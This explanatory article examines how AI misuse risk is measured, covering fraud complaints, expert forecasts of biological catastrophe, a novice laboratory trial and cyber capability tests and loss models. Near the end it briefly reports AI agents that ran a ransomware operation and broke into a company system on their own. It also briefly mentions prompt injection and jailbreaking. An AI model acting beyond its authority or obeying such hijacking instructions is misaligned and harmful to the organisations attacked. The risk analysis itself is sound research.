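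The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most AI-related losses came from investment fraud, which is costly with or without AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI increases the loss from a given fraud. The figures also provide little evidence that AI scams hit older people especially hard. People over 60 suffered 37% of all reported losses, and older adults suffered 39% of AI-related losses, calculated from a figure given by AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

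The FBI counts complaints that mention AI, so it misses cases in which the victim didn't notice that AI was used, and it warns that its figures may be too low. iTnews notes that AI featured in only about 7% of investment-fraud losses and concludes that most victims don't recognise it. That may be right, but the share would also be low if most of these criminals hadn't used AI.

The FBI's figures can also overstate AI's effect. If a scammer has a chatbot write an email he could have written himself, the loss counts toward the AI total even though AI didn't cause it. The $893 million could therefore be higher or lower than the losses that AI caused.

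### Incident databases and developers' reports

Fraud victims can file official complaints, but for most other misuse, the public evidence comes from incident databases and AI developers.

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on press reports that people submit. It can show what kinds of misuse happen, but is less reliable for judging how often each happens, because journalists are more likely to write about a fake video of a politician than about a routine fake invoice.

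Developers investigate their own users and publish some of what they find. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) cites such analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. According to Newsmax, OpenAI closed accounts in China in early 2026 whose owners were using its service for scams. Scott Augenbaum, a retired FBI supervisor, called this "a game of whack-a-mole". Banned scammers may open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model, where the developer can't see them.

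| Record | Who counts | What they miss | Is there a denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | Victims report, and the FBI sorts the complaints | Unreported crimes and AI that victims didn't notice | All complaints, but not all attempted frauds |
| Incident databases | Editors and volunteers, mostly from press reports | Anything the press doesn't cover | No |
| Developers' threat reports | Companies that investigate their own users | Undetected users, other companies' users and open-weight models | Companies know how much people use their models, but seldom publish a misuse rate |

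The last column matters because the number of AI users is growing too, so a count without a denominator can't show whether the rate of misuse is rising.

The evidence for 2026 consists mostly of individual cases and expert summaries. The Singapore Consensus, published in July by Bengio and colleagues, identifies cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery as the areas where misuse has grown most, and links open-weight models to many incidents. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so a comparable count for 2026 probably won't appear until spring 2027.

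### More reports don't always mean more misuse

Even that count will be hard to interpret. People who have read about the new AI section may be more likely to mention AI when they complain, so the number could rise even if criminals use AI no more than before. Keith Custer, an FBI agent in Baltimore, says total losses reported to the FBI rose from $10 billion to $20 billion in three years, but adds that "some of that may be new reporting", according to WMAR.

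A small rise in the share of scam losses that victims report could greatly increase the reported total. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported losses from scams, with or without AI, and estimates of more than $500 billion a year when unreported losses are included. If both figures cover the same kinds of scam in the same places, which is uncertain, victims report about 3.2% of their losses. Without any extra fraud, a rise to 4% would increase reported losses by about a quarter, which is close to the 26% growth in the FBI's total in 2025.

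Better detection has the same effect on developers' misuse figures. A company that doubles its team of investigators will probably find more misuse.

Counts of complaints that mention AI can also understate AI-assisted fraud. The FBI says AI-generated material is getting harder to detect. If cloned voices become good enough that nobody suspects them, these complaints could drop while the fraud rises.

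A survey that asks randomly chosen people the same questions every year would avoid some of these problems because it doesn't depend on who decides to complain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting, which collects reports of harm after companies release their models. These reports would help regulators discover new kinds of harm, but their number would be a poor guide to trends in the first few years because it would rise as people learned that the reporting system existed.

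### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened rely on judgement, because there are no complaints to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT FutureTech study of 272 AI experts, used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

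The category closest to deliberate misuse is "weapons and cyberattacks". If governments and companies add no new AI-specific protections, the experts' average probability that it causes a catastrophe by 2030 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 28%. With practical, cost-effective protections, the average drops to 12%. For "dangerous capabilities", a broader category that also includes accidents and AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, the average drops from 21.5% to 12%. The two categories overlap, so their probabilities can't be added.

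The experts therefore think sensible protections would remove a little under half of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask whether any particular measure would work, and they described the protections in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

The 21% chance of catastrophe covers financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as a million deaths. A cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already exceeded that every year.

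The probabilities may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that their participants are specialists in AI risk with no proven record in forecasting, and that specialists who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't. In earlier research, subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. The 21% is evidence that people who study these risks take them seriously, but it is too uncertain to use as an annual attack rate.

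Neither scenario specified what AI would be able to do by 2030, so each expert had to assume a timeline. Two experts could have given the same 21% for different reasons, one expecting very capable AI and good defences, and the other expecting weaker AI and poor defences. All the experts answered before the large advances in hacking in April 2026, and the study doesn't show how much those would have changed their answers.

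## How does an assumed AI capability change the forecast of a biological disaster?

The experts in the MIT FutureTech survey each had to guess what AI could do by 2030. Researchers can remove that guess by specifying a capability and asking experts how much it would change the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice for biological disasters, and the results are hard to reconcile. In its first study, the median expert thought the yearly risk would be five times as high if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. AI had already done so by April 2025. Yet months later, a new panel gave about the same risk as the first panel had before it considered the test.

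### A historical rate of zero

Forecasters have very few past biological attacks to work from and disagree about which to count. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the biological questions in the institute's 2022 tournament, reports that some participants wanted to count only confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons, while others wanted to add failed attempts, suspected uses, or cases in which someone would have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most counted only events that would have met the question's criteria, which gave a historical rate of zero for most of the questions about these weapons. No non-state group is even suspected of having killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon.

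They also disagreed about motive. Many saw little reason to use a weapon that is hard to aim and expensive to develop when guns and bombs are available. Others thought such a weapon might appeal to a state without nuclear weapons, or to a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says attacks are rare partly because people with the motive seldom have the expertise and resources.

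With so little history to go on, forecasts varied widely. After the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.012% chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among seven specialists in biological risk was 1.01%, about 84 times as high.

Williams pointed out that the tournament asked participants for one overall estimate of the risk, so each had to guess which policies governments would adopt. She suggested asking for the risk under different policies instead.

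### What the experts forecast in 2025

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on how assumed policies and AI capabilities would change the risk of a biological disaster. The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. At a constant rate, that would mean one such epidemic about every 330 years.

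*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute post about the study, explains the conditional questions. For each of 13 possible AI capabilities, participants assumed that AI had reached a certain result in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast the risk for 2028 again. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

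The test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it, a skill that people usually learn by practice. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and scored 22% on average.

Another scenario came closer to an actual attack. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, which is oddly lower than the 1.5% for AI with a good test score. In the influenza scenario, AI has already given a huge number of people a dangerous skill, whereas a good test score only suggests that it might. Perhaps some experts thought that AI with a virologist's judgement would also help skilled people, or help with worse viruses. It is at least as likely that the medians are too imprecise for a difference of 0.25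 percentage points to be meaningful.

Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts invited completed the survey, which took many hours. As in the MIT FutureTech survey, those who volunteered may be more worried than their colleagues.

### The arithmetic of a conditional forecast

A forecaster's overall risk is a weighted average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it. If *p* is the chance that the capability arrives:

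overall risk = *p* × risk with the capability + (1 − *p*) × risk without it

Suppose an expert gives AI a 5% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does. That case contributes 5% of 1.5%, or 0.075 percentage points, to the overall risk of 0.3%. The other 0.225 points come from the 95% of cases in which AI falls short, so the risk in those cases is 0.225 / 0.95, or about 0.24%.

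The 5% chance that the capability arrives in time is only an illustration, but anyone who forecasts a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk with the capability is implying, perhaps without noticing, that this chance is below 20%. At a 10% chance, the risk without the capability would be 0.17%, and at 20% it would be zero.

Once AI has the capability, *p* is 1 and the 0.24% no longer applies. An expert who meant her conditional forecast should now say 1.5%, even without new information about terrorists or viruses, unless something else has changed her mind.

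The difference adds up over several years. The chance of at least one such epidemic in five years is about 1.5% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and about 7.3% if the annual risk is 1.5%. What happens in 2028 is unlikely to show which figure was right, since the chance of no such epidemic that year is 99.7% at the lower risk and 98.5% at the higher.

### AI passed the test years early

The median survey respondent expected AI to match the top virology team after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested this with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team. The Forecasting Research Institute dates that result to April 2025, a few months after the survey. It says AI had probably also reached another of the survey's 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between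 2030 and 2040. METR (2026) also reports that o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

A planner who accepted the experts' dates would have kept estimating the risk at 0.3% or less for the rest of the decade. By the same experts' conditional forecast, the risk was five times as high almost from the start. Even if the experts were right about how dangerous the capability was, their error about when it would arrive would have misled the planner.

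### Why 1.5% does not follow automatically

The 0.24% in the example is sound for one expert, but the published figures are medians for a group, and medians don't have to fit the formula. Take three imaginary forecasters, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

| Forecaster | Chance of the capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
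| B | 5% | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| C | 50% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Median | 5% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The medians alone (5%, 1.5% and 0.3%) imply a risk of 0.24% without the capability, but the median of the three forecasters' own answers is 0.1%. The forecast for after the capability arrives is more robust, because the group's median would be exactly 1.5% if all three moved to their own conditional figures.

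A more serious limit is that the conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of AI's skill at virology. An expert asked to suppose that AI matches top virologists by early 2026 will imagine how that happened. She may picture a world in which AI has improved unexpectedly fast at everything, including planning and finding information. Part of her 1.5% forecast would then come from those other abilities, and a developer couldn't bring the risk back to 0.24% just by making its models worse at virology.

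The test score is also only indirect evidence of how much AI would help an attacker. Suppose she thinks a model this good is equally likely to help a great deal, making the risk 2.7%, or not at all, leaving it at 0.3%. Her forecast is then the average, 1.5%. If an experiment later shows that the model doesn't help, she should return to 0.3%, even though AI has passed the test. An experiment of this kind was available a year after the survey.

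### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet and 76 to have access to only the internet. Participants worked alone, with materials but almost no instructions, on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus.

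The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and lacked the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They included o3, which had matched the top virologists a few months earlier.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference of one person, so the trial found no sign that the models helped beginners to finish.

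The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant effect only about 36% of the time if the models had truly doubled the odds of finishing. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat such a result as evidence of safety unless they can show that any effect is too small to matter. This trial partly meets that standard. The upper end of its 95% interval for completing the core tasks is about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, which is consistent with a doubling but not with the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a dangerous one.

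People with language models did better than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models most likely helped beginners a little, mainly with getting started.

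Two explanations for the models' limited effect have very different implications for later models. One is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on recognising what a healthy sample looks like, both of which are hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The other is that the models' advice was often wrong and beginners couldn't tell. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

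Better models may not help beginners much for years if the main barrier is manual skill, but the benefit could grow quickly if the main barrier is wrong advice, because newer models make fewer mistakes. The transcripts suggest that wrong advice mattered more than many people had assumed, which is a reason not to be very reassured by the 2025 result.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports their median predictions.

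| Who forecast | Success with the internet only | Success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' median was the least accurate, though it is a rough figure because it comes from 17 people. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. The biosecurity experts' accuracy was between that of the other two groups.

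These forecasts overestimated AI, whereas the ones about AI tests underestimated it. Experts thought AI would take until after 2030 to match virologists on a test, but it took a few months. Forecasters then thought AI would more than double beginners' success in the laboratory, but it made no measurable difference. Someone who treats test scores and practical help as the same thing can easily make both errors. A forecaster who reacts to the first error by assuming that AI always exceeds expectations will make the second one worse.

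The same people also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. The median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

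A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is small for a result that surprised so many people, and the forecasters' other answers suggest why. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 25% of the group with language models succeeded, against 5% of the group with only the internet. The median risk in that case was 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in beginners' success rate would only slightly more than double the forecast of 0.3%.

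That pattern makes sense if most of the risk does not come from beginners. Suppose beginners account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, and that part rises in proportion to their success. The other 0.2 points come from laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists, and stay the same. A fivefold gain in beginners' success then gives a total of 0.7%, which matches the forecasters' answer. A tenfold gain, to 50% success, gives 1.2%, close to their median of 1.3%. The split fits their answers well, though these are again medians and the forecasters may not have reasoned this way.

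Another model linking laboratory skill to risk gives beginners more weight. According to the summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the model draws on historical cases, expert opinion and rates of comparable events. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also makes a significant difference in a study of attack planning. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies nearly two million deaths per epidemic.

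Here, the risk rises by 0.5 percentage points if 10 more people in every hundred have the skill. For Parry and colleagues' forecasters, it rises by 0.4 points if 20 more in every hundred do. Some of the difference is reasonable, because making a complete virus is harder than finishing three separate tasks and a person who can do it is more dangerous. Both estimates depend mainly on how many people would attempt an attack, which neither a test nor a laboratory trial can measure.

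### Why the later panel did not say 1.5%

The earlier panel raised its forecast of a biological disaster from 0.3% to 1.5% under a condition that o3 had already met by the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, in the second half of 2025. The new panel still forecast 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's forecast without that condition.

The trial can't be the reason, because the panel gave that answer before it saw the results. The definition of the outbreak can't be the reason either, because the new panel's question was broader. It covered outbreaks that caused at least 100,000 deaths *or* $1 trillion in damage, and it explicitly included accidental releases, so the forecast should have been higher, if anything.

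The change in participants probably explains a good deal of the difference, because replacing the members of a group whose forecasts vary 200-fold can easily move the median. Superforecasters made up 30 of the 77 new participants, but we can't assume that they alone kept the figure low, since generalist forecasters in the 2025 study reacted to the virology test much as the experts did.

The original 1.5% may also have been too high. People asked to "suppose AI could match the best virologists" may be led to think the capability must be important, and to raise their forecast to show that they noticed. The same capability seems less alarming once it has arrived without visibly changing the world. Some of the new panel may not have known about o3's result, and others may have known about it but thought it unimportant.

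Asking the original 46 experts again would help separate these explanations. If they now said 1.5%, the two panels would hold different views. If they said 0.3%, their conditional forecasts would have been a poor guide to their later beliefs, and planners should be wary of similar forecasts about capabilities that don't yet exist.

### Newer models and skilled people

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as a "snapshot". Most participants' work took place before GPT-5 came out, and models have improved a great deal since. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

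No one has published such a repeat with 2026 models. The newer evidence comes mostly from work on a computer, where AI helps much more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites a study in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Hindustan Times reports, beginners with language models scored 28%, better than the experts' 22% but only about half of the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored on their own. As AI agents need less direction, that gap may shrink even if the models' knowledge of biology doesn't improve.

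A small trial from November 2026 shows how hard it is to measure an AI model's effect on biological risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial, which the AI developer ran before releasing its model, Beam. Twenty beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with an existing model, Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but only two people with Kimi K3 and one with Beam scored above zero. Reflection calls the estimates uncertain. The trial had no group with only the internet, so it can't show whether either model was better than a search engine.

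How much AI helps skilled people is a separate and possibly more important question. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the steps, so the models' mistakes would hinder her less. Anthropic ran a related test of Claude Mythos Preview, in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. The plans scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, though none was fully workable. Producing a weapon takes much more than a better plan, and no laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts.

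A forecast of 0.2% or 0.3% a year is reasonable for mid-2025 models used by beginners. Raising it to 1.5% because of a test score would mean trusting the test over an experiment that measured practical help more directly. But someone who still uses 0.2% for late-2026 models is assuming, without good evidence, that more than a year of rapid progress has made no difference in the laboratory and that experts gain no more than beginners did.

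### How much safeguards might help

Experts in the 2025 study also made forecasts for the scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but with two safeguards added. AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and screen orders for anything suspicious. With both safeguards in place, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

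The capability added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline forecast of 0.3%, and the safeguards removed 0.85 points, about nine tenths of the increase. The forecast also returned nearly to the baseline in a milder scenario where AI enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise the virus.

On these figures, whether governments adopt the safeguards matters almost as much as whether AI reaches the capability. DNA screening is especially attractive because even an attacker with excellent advice has to obtain the material, so screening doesn't depend on knowing which model the attacker used or when a dangerous capability will arrive.

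The 0.4% estimate deserves the same caution as the 1.5%, though. It concerns a hypothetical world, and the experts may have imagined screening that works better than a real system would. It also assumes both safeguards are in place, but the safeguard for AI models is not, because developers still publish open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier.

DNA screening has advanced further. Homeland Security Newswire lists a November 2026 report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. The rules drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to the report. The study's forecast assumed legal requirements in all the major economies, so much of the benefit would disappear if buyers could order from a country without such requirements.

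## How does growing cyber capability change forecasts of attacks?

If AI made a biological disaster five times as likely, the change might not appear in the records for decades. Cyberattacks are cheap and frequent, so a change in their rate should appear much sooner. If one kind of attack succeeds about 128 times a year and the attacks are independent, chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 11, so a doubling to 256 would be obvious within a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives similar reasons for studying cyberattacks first: AI is already raising the risk, and the risk is easier to quantify.

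The records are still incomplete. Companies may hide a break-in to protect their reputation, victims can't report spying they haven't noticed, and failed attempts are seldom recorded.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI could add to attacks. AI can help a human attacker, which mostly makes each attempt more likely to work. It can also carry out a whole attack itself, which could let one person run many attacks at once.

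### How fast AI's hacking skills are growing

In early 2024, AI models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed 50%.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software. It asks models to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in September 2025.

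In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. In February 2026, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase it almost sixfold in a year. The horizon has to double about 4.9 times to get from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day. Counting from Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would happen around the start of 2029 at the slower rate and around September 2027 at the faster one.

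Both dates were too late. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

It also can't measure how long the new models' horizons are, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and it has few human timings for the six longest tasks. The 4.7-month figure is more robust, since leaving out any one of the earlier models only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

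AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A well-funded attacker wouldn't face that limit, so the published horizons probably understate what the models can do on tasks like these.

### A network with nobody defending it

Real attacks take many steps, so AISI also built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Models first completed it in spring 2026. In AISI's May results, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

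The test networks are small, and the attacker starts inside them. Nobody watches for intruders or shuts down machines that behave strangely, so a model can score full marks even if its activity would be easy to detect.

Suppose an attacker gets into 30% of the companies it tries, AI then completes the attack 60% of the time if nobody interferes, and security staff stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The overall chance of success is 30% × 60% × 20%, or 3.6%. The cyber range measures only the 60%, so a forecaster who used that figure as the chance of a successful attack would overestimate it by a factor of almost 17.

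AISI says its results don't show how well models would do against defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to its tests. Until then, the ranges are good evidence that AI can sustain a long attack on its own, but weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed against a company with competent security staff.

### From a test score to an estimate of losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed public attempt to use test scores to estimate losses from cyberattacks. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. Each model works like the simple misuse formula given earlier, but adds a fourth number, the average loss per successful attack.

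They publish one example in full. It concerns organised groups of about ten criminals who use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals lock a victim's files, steal copies and demand money. Without AI, the estimate is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

All of these inputs are estimates. Murray and colleagues start from an estimated 700 criminals and gangs that carry out ransomware attacks, and narrow these down to the 10 or so groups that fit the scenario. They think the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40. They estimate 150 attempts based on how much work ten people can do, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often a group would need to succeed to keep going, and they settle on 200.

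The 6.4% is the chance that an attacker gets through all nine steps, each of which has a 50% to 90% chance of success. The loss of about $0.8 million is mostly the cost of recovery. Ransom accounts for $165,000 of it, after allowing for the 70% of victims who don't pay.

Murray and colleagues checked whether the estimated total was plausible. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these groups, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Recorded ransoms in 2024 came to $813 million, so the estimate is at least about the right size.

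Because the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, small improvements at every step can greatly raise the overall chance. If AI raised the average chance per step from about 74% to 80% by improving every step, the overall chance would double to 13%. Making the weakest step certain to succeed would also double it, but doing the same for one of the 90% steps would raise it only to 7.1%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues for this kind of model partly because it can reveal such bottlenecks. A high score on a test of a skill that isn't a bottleneck may hardly change the number of attacks.

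Murray and colleagues used two tests to account for AI. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to re-estimate each input, supposing that AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones. One set of estimates is for the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Another is for AI that could solve every task in both tests.

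This takes thousands of estimates, so for most of the work a language model stood in for the experts, using five invented professional backgrounds. The table's results for the ransomware example come from multiplying the most likely values, the same rough method that produced the $102 million figure.

| Input | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
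| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.92 million | $0.95 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | About 280 | About 620 |
| Total loss per year | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

### Which input matters most?

From the first column to the last, the chance of success grows by a factor of 2.2 and the number of groups by a factor of almost 1.8. Attempts per group rise by a quarter, and the loss per attack rises by slightly less. In this example, AI increases losses mostly by making attacks succeed more often and by attracting more groups.

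That doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Murray and colleagues found that the most important input varied across the nine models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues instead that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing that shortage. If so, attempts should rise a lot. The simulated experts expected only a small rise because criminals who attack more often need more equipment and are more likely to get caught.

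Both could be partly right. Murray and colleagues estimate that an average attempt takes four to five person-days. If AI did half of that work, a group could make about twice as many attempts. Whether it would do so depends on how much it fears the police, and the answers of a language model playing an expert are not strong evidence about that.

The choice of experts matters more than any single input. For the ransomware example, Murray and colleagues also asked nine human specialists, whose estimates of the increase in total losses were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The two sets of estimates were mostly similar for the chance of success at each step but differed for quantities, such as how many criminals would join in, which no hacking test measures.

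Even with the language model's estimates, yearly losses with the AI of October 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from $9 million to $1.7 billion in the full simulation, which allows for uncertainty in every input. The most likely value is $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million doesn't show that AI added nothing, because the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the $102 million is a simple product.

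Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, without safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. If new defences instead stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the 620 in the last column would fall to 310, close to the number for October 2025.

A forecast for a particular year also needs a date when AI will reach the capability level in each column. By the end of 2025, the best Cybench score was 82%, so on that test AI had moved more than halfway from the middle column to the last one in about three months. A planner who expected that progress to take until 2028 would have used the wrong column for two years, even if their model of criminals was perfect.

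### What attackers have done with AI so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The company also said that Claude's output sometimes included made-up results, so the attackers had to check it.

The case partly conflicts with SaferAI's model of state espionage, in which the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected harm. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would hinder highly skilled spies, and Claude's invented results fit that idea, but the group presumably thought AI was worth using. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the reduction came from the language model's ranges being too narrow. Anthropic's report doesn't show whether the spies achieved more than they would have without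 AI, because nobody knows how many organisations they would have attacked otherwise.

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation run by an AI agent, according to *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) by the insurer Resilience. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) says the operation ran from start to finish without human control, and also mentions an AI model that broke into a working company system on its own. Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 are not human misuse, so anyone counting attacks should count them separately.

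Neither case led to a claim at Resilience. In the first half of 2026, the insurer saw no losses from attack methods specific to AI. These methods include prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system, but not using a chatbot to write a more convincing deceptive email. Resilience says AI is making such deception much more effective. The absence of losses therefore shows that attacks on companies' AI systems had not yet cost its customers money, but not how much AI contributed to ordinary attacks.

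Insurance data have other gaps. The BIS, an organisation of central banks, cites an estimate that insurance covers about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Small and medium-sized companies, the victims in SaferAI's ransomware example, are the most underinsured.

Losses were also growing long before AI could hack. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, reports that the median yearly loss from a security breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. That is about 20% a year on average, so a 20% rise next year might have nothing to do with AI. Growth well above that trend would be better evidence of AI's effect, especially if it were fastest in the kinds of attack where AI helps most.

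*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes cyberattacks as growing in number and variety, but that growth alone doesn't show how much AI has added to the older trend. There is good evidence that attackers use AI, but no public count yet shows how many more attacks succeed because of it.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

AI that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends a lot on who finds a flaw first and how fast they act.

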